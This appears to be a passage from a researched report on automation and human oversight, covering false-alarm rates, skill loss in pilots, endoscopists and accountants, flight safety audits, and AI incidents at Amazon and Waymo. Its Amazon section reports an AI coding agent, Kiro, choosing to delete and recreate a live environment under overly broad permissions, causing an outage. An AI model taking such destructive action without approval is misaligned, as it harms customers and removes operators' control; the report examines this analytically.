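Of the 5,090 warnings, 95 are right, or about 2%. The software looks accurate by both of its advertised figures, but sound decisions are so common that false flags on even 5% of them far outnumber the real faults. Catching every fault would still leave only about 2% of warnings right, while cutting the false flags from 5% to 0.5% of sound decisions would raise the share to 16%.

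Operators learn this from experience. A new operator has about an even chance of seeing only false warnings in the first 37. If each warning takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend nearly nine hours checking for every fault they find. If fixing a fault later takes less time than that, it makes sense to ignore the warnings, and an operator who does will be right 98% of the time.

That operator will also miss every fault the software catches, so all 100 faults get through, as if the company had never bought the software. If one of them causes a blackout, investigators will find a correct warning that somebody dismissed, and the dismissal will look like negligence. The accident report may not mention the 50 or so false warnings for each real one.

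Whether ignoring the warnings is a mistake therefore depends on how much harm a fault could do and who would bear it. If a fault could cut power to a city, nine hours of checking is worthwhile. But the operator has to do the checking every day, while the company and its customers would bear most of the harm from a blackout. A company should count the warnings as a safeguard only if it gives staff enough time to check every one.

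The same software also makes the opposite error more likely. An unflagged decision has only about a one in 19,000 chance of being faulty, so operators have little reason to check unflagged decisions and will probably miss the five faults among them. They may also keep trusting the absence of flags after the software has broken down, as operators did at FirstEnergy.

### Short sessions, frequent faults and student participants

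Real faults may be as rare as in this example, but experimenters can't wait for them, so they make the machine fail far more often than anyone would accept in a control room. Skitka's aid was wrong 12 times in 67 minutes, about once every five and a half minutes. If the aid had been wrong once in 1,000 events, a student working at the same pace would have needed about 133 hours to encounter 12 errors.

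Frequent faults in the experiments probably make participants more careful than operators whose machine has worked for years, so the results could understate how often people miss a real failure. They could also overstate it, because a student taking part for course credit loses nothing by following bad advice, while a nuclear operator could lose a licence or cause an accident, and has procedures and colleagues to consult. The experiments alone don't show which effect is stronger, so their percentages don't transfer to a workplace even where the general pattern does.

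*Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test facility, concludes that students can stand in for expert operators to help identify safety concerns about workload. The conclusion does not cover supervising automation, which the researchers left for future work. Skitka's students had learned the whole task that day, whereas an expert knows what a reading should be and can notice when a machine's advice makes no sense.

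Testing professionals solves only part of the problem. The pathologists judged images on a website, with no patient waiting for the result, and were under time pressure from a countdown rather than a backlog of cases. The nuclear crews worked in a realistic control room, but few crews took part. An experiment of an hour or two is also too short for anyone to lose a skill through lack of practice, so researchers have to measure that loss in people who have worked with automation for months or years.

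## Measurements of human skill after automation

The best way to find out whether automation has caused people to lose a skill would be to test them without it before it is introduced and again after years of use, alongside similar people who never had it. Studies of pilots, doctors and accountants have each lacked part of this comparison.

People who do worse without a machine may have lost a skill through disuse, as Bainbridge predicted. They may never have learned it, because the machine was already doing the work when they joined. Or they may still have the skill but make less effort because they are used to the machine's help. A poor test score could result from any of these, but someone who is only making less effort does not need retraining.

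### Which flying skills held up

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from basic instruments, but only two still practised it at least sometimes.

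The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. On the landing approach they stayed within 300 feet of the assigned altitude every time, and within 10 knots of the assigned speed in 93 of 96 cases. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual conditions and two of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which condition was harder.

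The pilots did much worse at the mental work of flying without automation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had been practising. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

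The researchers also switched off the fault warnings without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters. The other five all strayed from their altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was wrong, a problem similar to the one on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Unlike the Air France co-pilot, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning between four and 13 times.

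These pilots could control the aircraft, but many lost track of where it was or could not quickly make sense of conflicting instruments, so the common claim that pilots forget how to fly is too broad. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite found a similar difference between the two kinds of skill in pilots who had stopped flying for four months after training. That experiment is better evidence of decay, because the researchers knew the pilots had been proficient when they stopped. Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. The pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. The co-pilot in the simulator had instructions not to point out problems, so a real crew might have caught some of the errors.

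Mind-wandering may explain part of the result. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. But the pilots whose minds wandered more may have made more errors only because they were paying less attention that day. The study tested only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

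### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it or not depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence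 interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the centres also became busier over the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. A doctor in a hurry may find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the doctors had hurried, because they had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

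The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and age can't explain much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain the whole fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop from about 65% to 37%, but the median age dropped only from 62 to 59. A change in the reasons for examination is harder to rule out, because the records gave no reason for 37% of patients.

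Without a comparison with centres that had no AI, it is hard to tell whether detection was falling anyway or whether the first period was unusually good. The detection rate fell the most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is lower than their rate before they had AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were rushing, the rates with and without AI would both have been low. But both would also have been low if the doctors had become less skilled and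 the AI only partly made up for it.

The fall may also matter less for patients than it appears, because the average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The Polish researchers were more cautious when they replied to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is genuine. The data support this more cautious interpretation better.

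### Null results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the rates in the table can be compared within a row but not between countries.

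| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but there is little sign that the gain lasted. Their later detection rate looks higher than their original one mainly because the three doctors with the highest original rates performed 71% of the later examinations, up from 41%. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's later rate would still have been about 36%.

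When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may wear off once the AI is gone, which would point more to a habit of relying on AI than to a lost skill. Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite make such a habit plausible, though neither can show a lasting loss. In one, endoscopists' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

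The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling either. The experienced doctors' figures are uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also gained more than a year's experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

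*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Kudo, Ide and colleagues) found no decline in doctors' unaided detection at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved even in the rooms without AI. They could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study is stronger evidence against a large loss of unaided skill than for any benefit to it.

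The largest recent study, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), examines performance with the AI on. It covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, where endoscopists of every skill level found more adenomas with AI. A hospital whose AI is nearly always available might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for that gain.

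### An accounting firm without its software

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that had automated fixed-asset accounting and then stopped using the software. Fixed-asset accounting means recording what a company's buildings and equipment are worth and spreading their cost over the years of use. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the firm removed the software during a major reorganisation, and the accountants could not do this work without it, which caused serious problems for clients.

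Nobody had noticed the loss of skill while the software ran, because managers saw the finished accounts, which seemed to be in order. For example, suppose a client buys a machine for €50,000 and spreads the cost over ten years, so the software enters €5,000 a year. After four years, the machine has a book value of €30,000, and the client sells it for €25,000, making a loss of €5,000. If the software calculates this loss too, an accountant can approve the entry without knowing how to calculate it, and neither the accountant nor a manager has any reason to check whether the accountant could.

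Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss of skill to complacency in both the staff and the organisation. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the results. The "vicious circle" in the paper's title arises because people who understand the work less have to rely on the software more.

An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes how a company and its employees recovered after losing software of the same kind. The paper calls the company an IT service firm, but it is probably the same case. The expertise was therefore not lost permanently, but the firm had to rebuild it while clients waited for their accounts.

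Of these cases, this is the clearest example of people being unable to do a job without a machine, but it is also the least precise. It concerns one firm, and without test scores from before the software was introduced, it is hard to tell accountants who had forgotten the work from any who joined later and never learned it.

### People who have always had the machine

The pilots in the simulator had learned to fly by hand first, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply if airlines reduce that training. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. These studies therefore can't show what happens to people who train only with AI. In a letter published next to the one by van de Sande and colleagues, the Israeli gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov fear that trainees who wait for the AI's markers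 may never learn to search the bowel systematically.

To test how training with AI affects unaided skill, researchers would have to train one group with AI and another without it, then compare both groups' unaided work. The programming experiments that Simkute and colleagues reviewed don't provide this comparison, because they mainly measured productivity and experience with the tools, not what programmers could do after losing them.

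None of these researchers tested control room operators. The pilots' results suggest that operators would keep their ability to work the controls longer than their ability to diagnose faults, which is usually the harder part of their job, but this is an inference from only 16 people doing a different job. A plant that is about to install AI could get direct evidence by testing its operators on simulated faults before the installation and every year afterward.

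### When a skill can go

Losing some skills does no harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that endoscopists who need to search less for growths can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors in the Polish study got better at anything else, so the study does not show this "skill reallocation" already happening, although van de Sande and colleagues claim it does. Their general argument is still sound, but they acknowledge that reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it would need if the AI were absent, degraded or misleading.

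Esko Penttinen, who worked on the accounting study, makes a similar distinction in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*. He writes that companies have to give up obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that a problem arises when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand.

An organisation can therefore let a skill lapse if nobody needs it to check the machine's work, and if the organisation can cope without the machine for as long as it would take to repair it or find someone with the skill. Pilots could stop practising with radio beacons if their aircraft had another independent means of navigation, but they would still need to keep track of the aircraft's position to notice when any navigation system is wrong. The accounting firm did not meet these conditions, because it removed the software while its staff were still answerable for the accounts.

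Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the AI lab at the bank Santander, propose a formula for such judgements in *When Not to Automate*. They score each job from 0 to 1 for the risk of losing knowledge that nobody can fully write down, and recommend keeping a person in any job that reaches 0.70. One of their examples, a senior role that requires expert judgement and in which errors are serious, scores only about 0.56, so this rule would not block its automation. They assume that the risk rises by 0.03 a year, so the role would reach the limit in about five years, when the people who knew the work might already have left. The lab chose the formula's weights by consensus, not by measuring how quickly people lose a skill.

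## Observations of operators and interviews with them

Simulator tests like those of Casner and colleagues show what pilots can do when researchers take their computers away. They don't show how often pilots need those abilities on an ordinary day, and accident reports don't either. Suppose automation fails 1,000 times a year across an industry and operators prevent an accident in 990 cases. Investigators examine the other ten, and in all ten the operator failed. Someone who read only those reports might want to remove the operators, which could turn ten accidents a year into 1,000. To count the 990 accidents that operators prevented, researchers have to watch people at work or interview them.

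### Cook's account of everyday faults

The best-known case for studying ordinary work is *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), a list of 18 short points by Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago. Cook argued that systems such as hospitals, transport networks and power stations always run with some faults. Each fault is too small to cause an accident alone, so people treat it as minor. The system keeps working because it has backups and its staff find ways around the faults. If he is right, investigators would always find faults in such a system, even if there had been no accident.

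Cook also claimed that operators create safety continuously. Usually they pick a suitable routine from those they know, but sometimes they have to invent one. A grid operator might postpone work on one power line because she distrusts a sensor on the line next to it. If that prevents an overload, no record will show that she prevented one.

Cook's third claim is that hindsight distorts judgement, as it can when investigators reconstruct a crash. He described every action by an operator as a gamble, including those that turn out well. On that view, an operator who ignores warnings that are nearly always false may be making a reasonable bet, even if one turns out to be real.

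Cook's list is a practitioner's synthesis. It contains no data, and Cook never published it in a journal, although people in aviation and software often quote it. Some of its points are too sweeping to test. No accident record could contradict the statement that catastrophe is "always just around the corner", and Perrow's prediction that an accident will happen "eventually" has the same weakness. But observers can check Cook's claim that people work around faults all day. High-reliability researchers did this on aircraft carriers, and airlines have since done it on thousands of flights.

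### Audits of normal flights

In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit's spare seat on a scheduled flight and records what goes wrong and how the crew respond. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) recommends observing at least 50 flights in each of an airline's fleets. Most of the observers are pilots from the same airline, and they interrupt only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger.

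In *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, Merritt and Klinect (2006) explain how observers distinguish threats, such as a storm or a late change of runway, from errors, which the crew make. For each error, the observer notes what it was, who made it, whether anyone noticed and what happened next. Suppose a crew due to land on runway 26L enter 26R into the flight computer. If the second pilot notices while checking the entry, the observer records an error that the crew caught. If the aircraft starts flying towards the wrong runway, the observer also records an "undesired aircraft state", meaning that the crew's error has clearly reduced the safety margin.

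The results support Cook's first claim. Across 4,532 flights at 25 airlines, crews averaged about four threats and about three errors per flight. About 80% of flights had at least one error, and about a third had an undesired aircraft state.

Of every 100 errors, about 25 led to another error or an undesired state, and the other 75 had no recorded consequence. Crews either did not notice or did not respond to about 45 of the 100, so they responded to about 55. Some of those 55 may have had consequences anyway, so the crews' responses can account for between 30 and 55 of the 75 harmless errors. The other 20 to 45 did no harm even without a response from the crew, perhaps because they were trivial or because a later safeguard made up for them.

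Many of the errors were probably trivial. Observers count any departure from the intentions of the crew or the airline, so an airline with more rules will tend to record more errors. About half of all errors were procedural, such as a missed callout, but procedural errors made up less than a quarter of the errors with consequences. Three-quarters of the errors with consequences involved handling the aircraft, which includes choosing the wrong automation settings. The pattern of errors can be more useful than the total. The FAA points out that if half of all crews get the same callout wrong, the fault is probably in the procedure.

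Crews may behave unusually well with an observer behind them, which researchers call "angel performance". To reduce this effect, airlines promise confidentiality and no punishment, let crews refuse an observer, and wait at least a year after a major accident before starting an audit. These measures can't remove the effect entirely, and crews who refuse may differ from those who accept. Observed crews probably check more carefully, so crews on unobserved flights may catch a smaller share of errors.

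Continental Airlines reported that approaches outside its limits fell 70% between its first full audit in 1996 and its second in 2000. The airline had used the findings of the first audit to train its pilots, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the training contributed. By the second audit, pilots may also have had a better idea of what observers looked for.

### What the 2013 working group found

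Audits are most informative when researchers can compare them with accidents. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) made that comparison. The working group's members came from the FAA, aircraft manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities, and they drew on sources with different weaknesses.

| Source | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited flights | 9,155 | Crews knew that someone was watching |
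| Observers' written accounts | Over 2,200 | Covered only crews rated outstanding or poor to marginal at using automation |
| Voluntary incident reports | 734 | People wrote them from memory and chose whether to report |
| Investigations of accidents and major incidents | 26 and 20 | Few cases, all of them serious |
| Interviews | 11 operators, 6 manufacturers and 1 training organisation | Opinions, often from organisations with an interest in the findings |

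The group's first finding was that pilots regularly reduce risk and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered into the flight computer. When air traffic control asked for a descent that the automation could not easily fly, pilots often switched to a simpler mode and kept recalculating the descent themselves. One airline described a computer that accepted a certain altitude restriction but then gave wrong guidance for meeting it. The entry could look correct at a glance, so the pilots had to know about the flaw.

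The audits also show why investigators need a baseline from normal flights. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights, while accident investigators had named one as a factor in 15% of the accidents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a malfunction can be present without contributing to an accident. But if a fifth of normal flights have a malfunction, finding one after a crash is weak evidence that it caused the crash.

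The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also found that pilots sometimes rely on automation too much and are reluctant to intervene. Pilots had been overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of the accidents the group reviewed, and out of the loop in over half. The group warned that these figures do not apply to accidents in general, because it had selected cases relevant to its work. The figures also depend on investigators' judgements of what pilots understood.

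The observers' accounts are useful because they include crews who did well. Problems with automation modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings crews received for their use of automation during climb and descent. Announcing and cross-checking each mode change, as procedures required, did not always prevent confusion. The crews who avoided it worked out in advance what the aircraft would do in each mode and briefed each other in more detail than the rules required.

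Observers also saw how a risky habit can persist. An approach is unstable if the aircraft's speed, height or configuration is outside set limits, and crews are then supposed to abandon the landing. They did so in only 3% of unstable approaches. In 87% they landed within all limits, and in the other 10% they landed safely but exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway. Of the crews who did abandon the landing, 98% exceeded a limit while climbing away. Pilots who break the rule therefore usually see a good result, while those who follow it have to perform a difficult manoeuvre. That doesn't make breaking the rule safer, because running off a runway is much more serious than exceeding a flap speed.

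The interviews were less reliable than the observations on some questions. Almost every organisation mentioned a possible decline in hand-flying skill, but few had direct evidence because airlines rarely measured it. Casner and colleagues later found that pilots' hand-flying skills had held up better than the mental skills they needed to navigate. Pilots' own reports are more useful for learning where they struggle. In a 2011 Boeing survey that the group cites, 61% of pilots said they repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system in their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said they had been adequately prepared.

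### How an airport plans automation

Operators usually encounter a new system after other people have decided what it will do. In *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) studied those decisions by interviewing nine members of the innovation department at Amsterdam Airport Schiphol. The department selects and tests equipment for a programme to make the airport's ground operations autonomous by 2050. Its projects include automatic boarding bridges and self-driving wheelchairs.

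The interviewees prioritized full automation and testing whether the technology worked on site, and left questions about workers and procedures until later. Joint learning between people and machines rarely continued after the pilot phase. This suggests that Bainbridge's "arbitrary collection of tasks" can arise when a team plans for full automation and considers workers last, so that the workers get whatever the equipment turns out not to do. The air traffic controllers' union made a similar complaint about SMART.

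The study has only nine interviewees, all from one airport and none of them a frontline worker. Their accounts are good evidence of the department's priorities, but the effect of those priorities on the people who later run the equipment is an inference. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues also judged the department against five design principles they had drawn up themselves from earlier research.

### Nurses and the Sepsis Watch alerts

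Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, an AI system that uses deep learning to estimate each emergency patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often find hard to diagnose early. Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who proposed the idea of the moral crumple zone, and Watkins followed staff who were using the system at Duke's hospital in North Carolina. Their 2020 report, *Repairing Innovation*, found that specialist nurses called rapid response nurses did most of the work of fitting the system into the hospital.

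The nurses had to pass the system's warnings on to doctors, which upset the usual hierarchy. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. The nurse Dina Sarro said that when they asked why the AI had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm" (quoted in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). The nurses developed new routines for presenting the warnings, and Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue it.

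This work affects how a hospital should interpret a trial of such a system. Suppose the software correctly flags 100 patients, and doctors act promptly on 80 of the warnings because nurses present them well. Without that help, they might act on only 40. A second hospital that bought the same software but had no nurses to spare would get half the benefit, even though the model was equally accurate. Nurses who are good at persuading doctors to act on warnings could also do harm by persuading them to act on false ones. The ethnography did not measure either effect, but it identified work that a test of the model's accuracy would miss.

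Elish's earlier paper on the project (2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit. PS News (2023) describes the research behind the later report as a two-year study. Elish worked closely with the developers and wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* with them (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). This gave her access to details an outsider might never see, but her evidence comes from a hospital that was committed to its system and willing to be studied. A hospital whose staff had abandoned a similar tool would have less reason to invite an anthropologist.

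Airline audits suggest how to count such work elsewhere. An observer could sit with the managers who receive SMART's recommendations and note which ones they check, what they check them against and who catches mistakes. The observer would probably see workarounds and extra duties within days, but rare errors would take much longer. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an observer who watches 50 has about a 5% chance of seeing a wrong one, and would need to watch about 3,000 for a 95% chance. To learn how staff respond to rare errors, a company would have to plant errors in a simulator or study past failures.

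## Incidents with AI systems and agents in live operations

Companies have had many AI failures in live operation, but independent investigators like those who study air crashes have examined very few. After an AI agent breaks an online service, the company that ran it usually holds the logs, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what employees tell journalists, and what the people affected wrote down at the time.

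### One outage at Amazon, two explanations

Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. In December 2025 it stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, change the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the installation the software ran on.

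Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to a user). Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

| | *Financial Times* sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A customer-facing system, for 13 hours | One service in one region, a "brief" interruption |
| Part played by AI | Kiro chose to delete the environment | AI tools were involved by coincidence |
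| Permissions | The agent had the same permissions as the engineer | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Second person's approval | Not needed, although normally required | Mandatory since the outage |
| Other outages | At least one more at AWS involving AI | A second event, but outside AWS |

The two accounts conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. Both describe the use of an AI tool, a role with overly broad permissions, and a missing check that Amazon later added. Amazon's rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The accounts contradict each other most clearly on the second event, which a spokesperson told GeekWire had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

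The Cost Explorer outage required both a destructive choice and a role that permitted it, so "user error" and "AI error" can both be accurate descriptions. Investigators of the Asiana crash faced a similar choice between attributing it to the crew and attributing it to the autothrottle.

How a company labels an incident affects what it fixes. Suppose engineers make 5,000 repairs a year using a role that lets them delete a live system. If a person would wrongly delete it in one repair out of 10,000, the company can expect an outage every two years. If an agent would do so in one repair out of 1,000, the company can expect five a year. Correcting the role would prevent all of these outages, which supports Amazon's emphasis on permissions. But the flawed role leads to ten times as many outages when agents use it, so a company that labels the event "user error" may not realise how urgently it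 needs to check its other roles.

The important question is therefore whether agents make such mistakes more often. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but gave no figures. A useful comparison would take similar tasks and count the harmful changes per 1,000 made with an agent and per 1,000 made without one.

Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, although users can change this. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention. If so, the engineers were not using this safeguard when the deletion happened.

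Both sides have a stake in how the outage is explained. As GeekWire points out, AWS sells agentic tools to its customers, so a story about an outage caused by AI is especially unwelcome to the company. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to judge how much they saw firsthand. Calling the outage "user error" blames the person nearest the system, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, although neither account identifies who set up the role.

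### Amazon's retail outages and the outdated wiki

In early March 2026, some customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts on Amazon's shopping site and app. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

The *Financial Times* then obtained a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. It described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many customers or systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had written to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently".

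Amazon told Rogelberg that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to an Amazon statement quoted in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

The note and the correction could both be accurate, because they count different things. If an engineer asks an agent how a system works and then writes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The total would be zero if only AI-written code counts, and at least one if AI advice counts too. The note's "trend" suggests more than one incident, so either the note used a broader definition or it was wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without the list of incidents.

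The engineer made a commission error, like the students in the laboratory experiments. The wiki page might also have misled someone who read it directly, but that person could have noticed an old date or the name of a system that no longer existed. An agent's summary can leave out such clues. The article from the Wharton business school calls the error a hallucination, which usually means the model made something up. Amazon describes something closer to the out-of-date repair list in the earlier grid example. A more capable model would help only if it checked the age of its sources.

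The accounts also disagree about what Amazon did next. The *Financial Times* reported that Treadwell's email announced a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Wharton's article presents additional senior reviews as fact. But Amazon told Rogelberg that it does not require junior and mid-level engineers to get this sign-off. The company may have dropped or narrowed a plan after the email, or the email may have described something less than a rule. Even with sign-off, a reviewer who didn't know that the wiki was out of date could easily have approved this change.

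### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

The best documented of these failures involved Waymo's driverless taxis on city streets, where city staff could record it independently of the company. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

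According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual number and answers took longer. As a result, some cars sat at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

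Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, together they add up to at least 53 vehicle-hours. Waymo cautions that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The two figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because a car that waited ten minutes at a signal and then crossed could be counted in both.

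Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative declined to give these numbers at a hearing, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the totals three weeks later, and only under pressure, but did not say how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also made on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

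The two accounts differ on several details. Waymo knew of two cases of first responders moving its cars, while the city documented at least four. Waymo also says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But the firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic there and had to move it to make room for other crews. That car may have stopped for a reason other than dark signals. SFMTA accepts that the city's records can't show the full effect on emergency services, or always separate it from the effect of the blackout itself.

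Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction resembles the one at Amazon. Each car stopped and requested help as designed, but the company had not made sure that people could respond to hundreds of requests at once.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

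A remote support service that normally has staff to spare can fail within minutes. Suppose a fleet has 800 vehicles that each send one help request an hour, and 35 staff who can each handle 30 requests an hour. The staff can handle 1,050 requests an hour and receive 800, so they are busy about three-quarters of the time. If a blackout then makes the vehicles send requests ten times as often, the staff receive 8,000 an hour, 6,950 more than they can handle. After ten minutes, about 1,160 requests are waiting.

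That is more requests than there are vehicles, so it could happen only if waiting cars kept sending new ones. If each waiting car sends one request, the queue grows more slowly, because a stopped car doesn't reach another dark signal. About 560 of the 800 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. The queue would level off at about 695 cars, when the 105 still moving send requests as fast as the staff can answer them. By then, each car would be waiting about 40 minutes for a reply.

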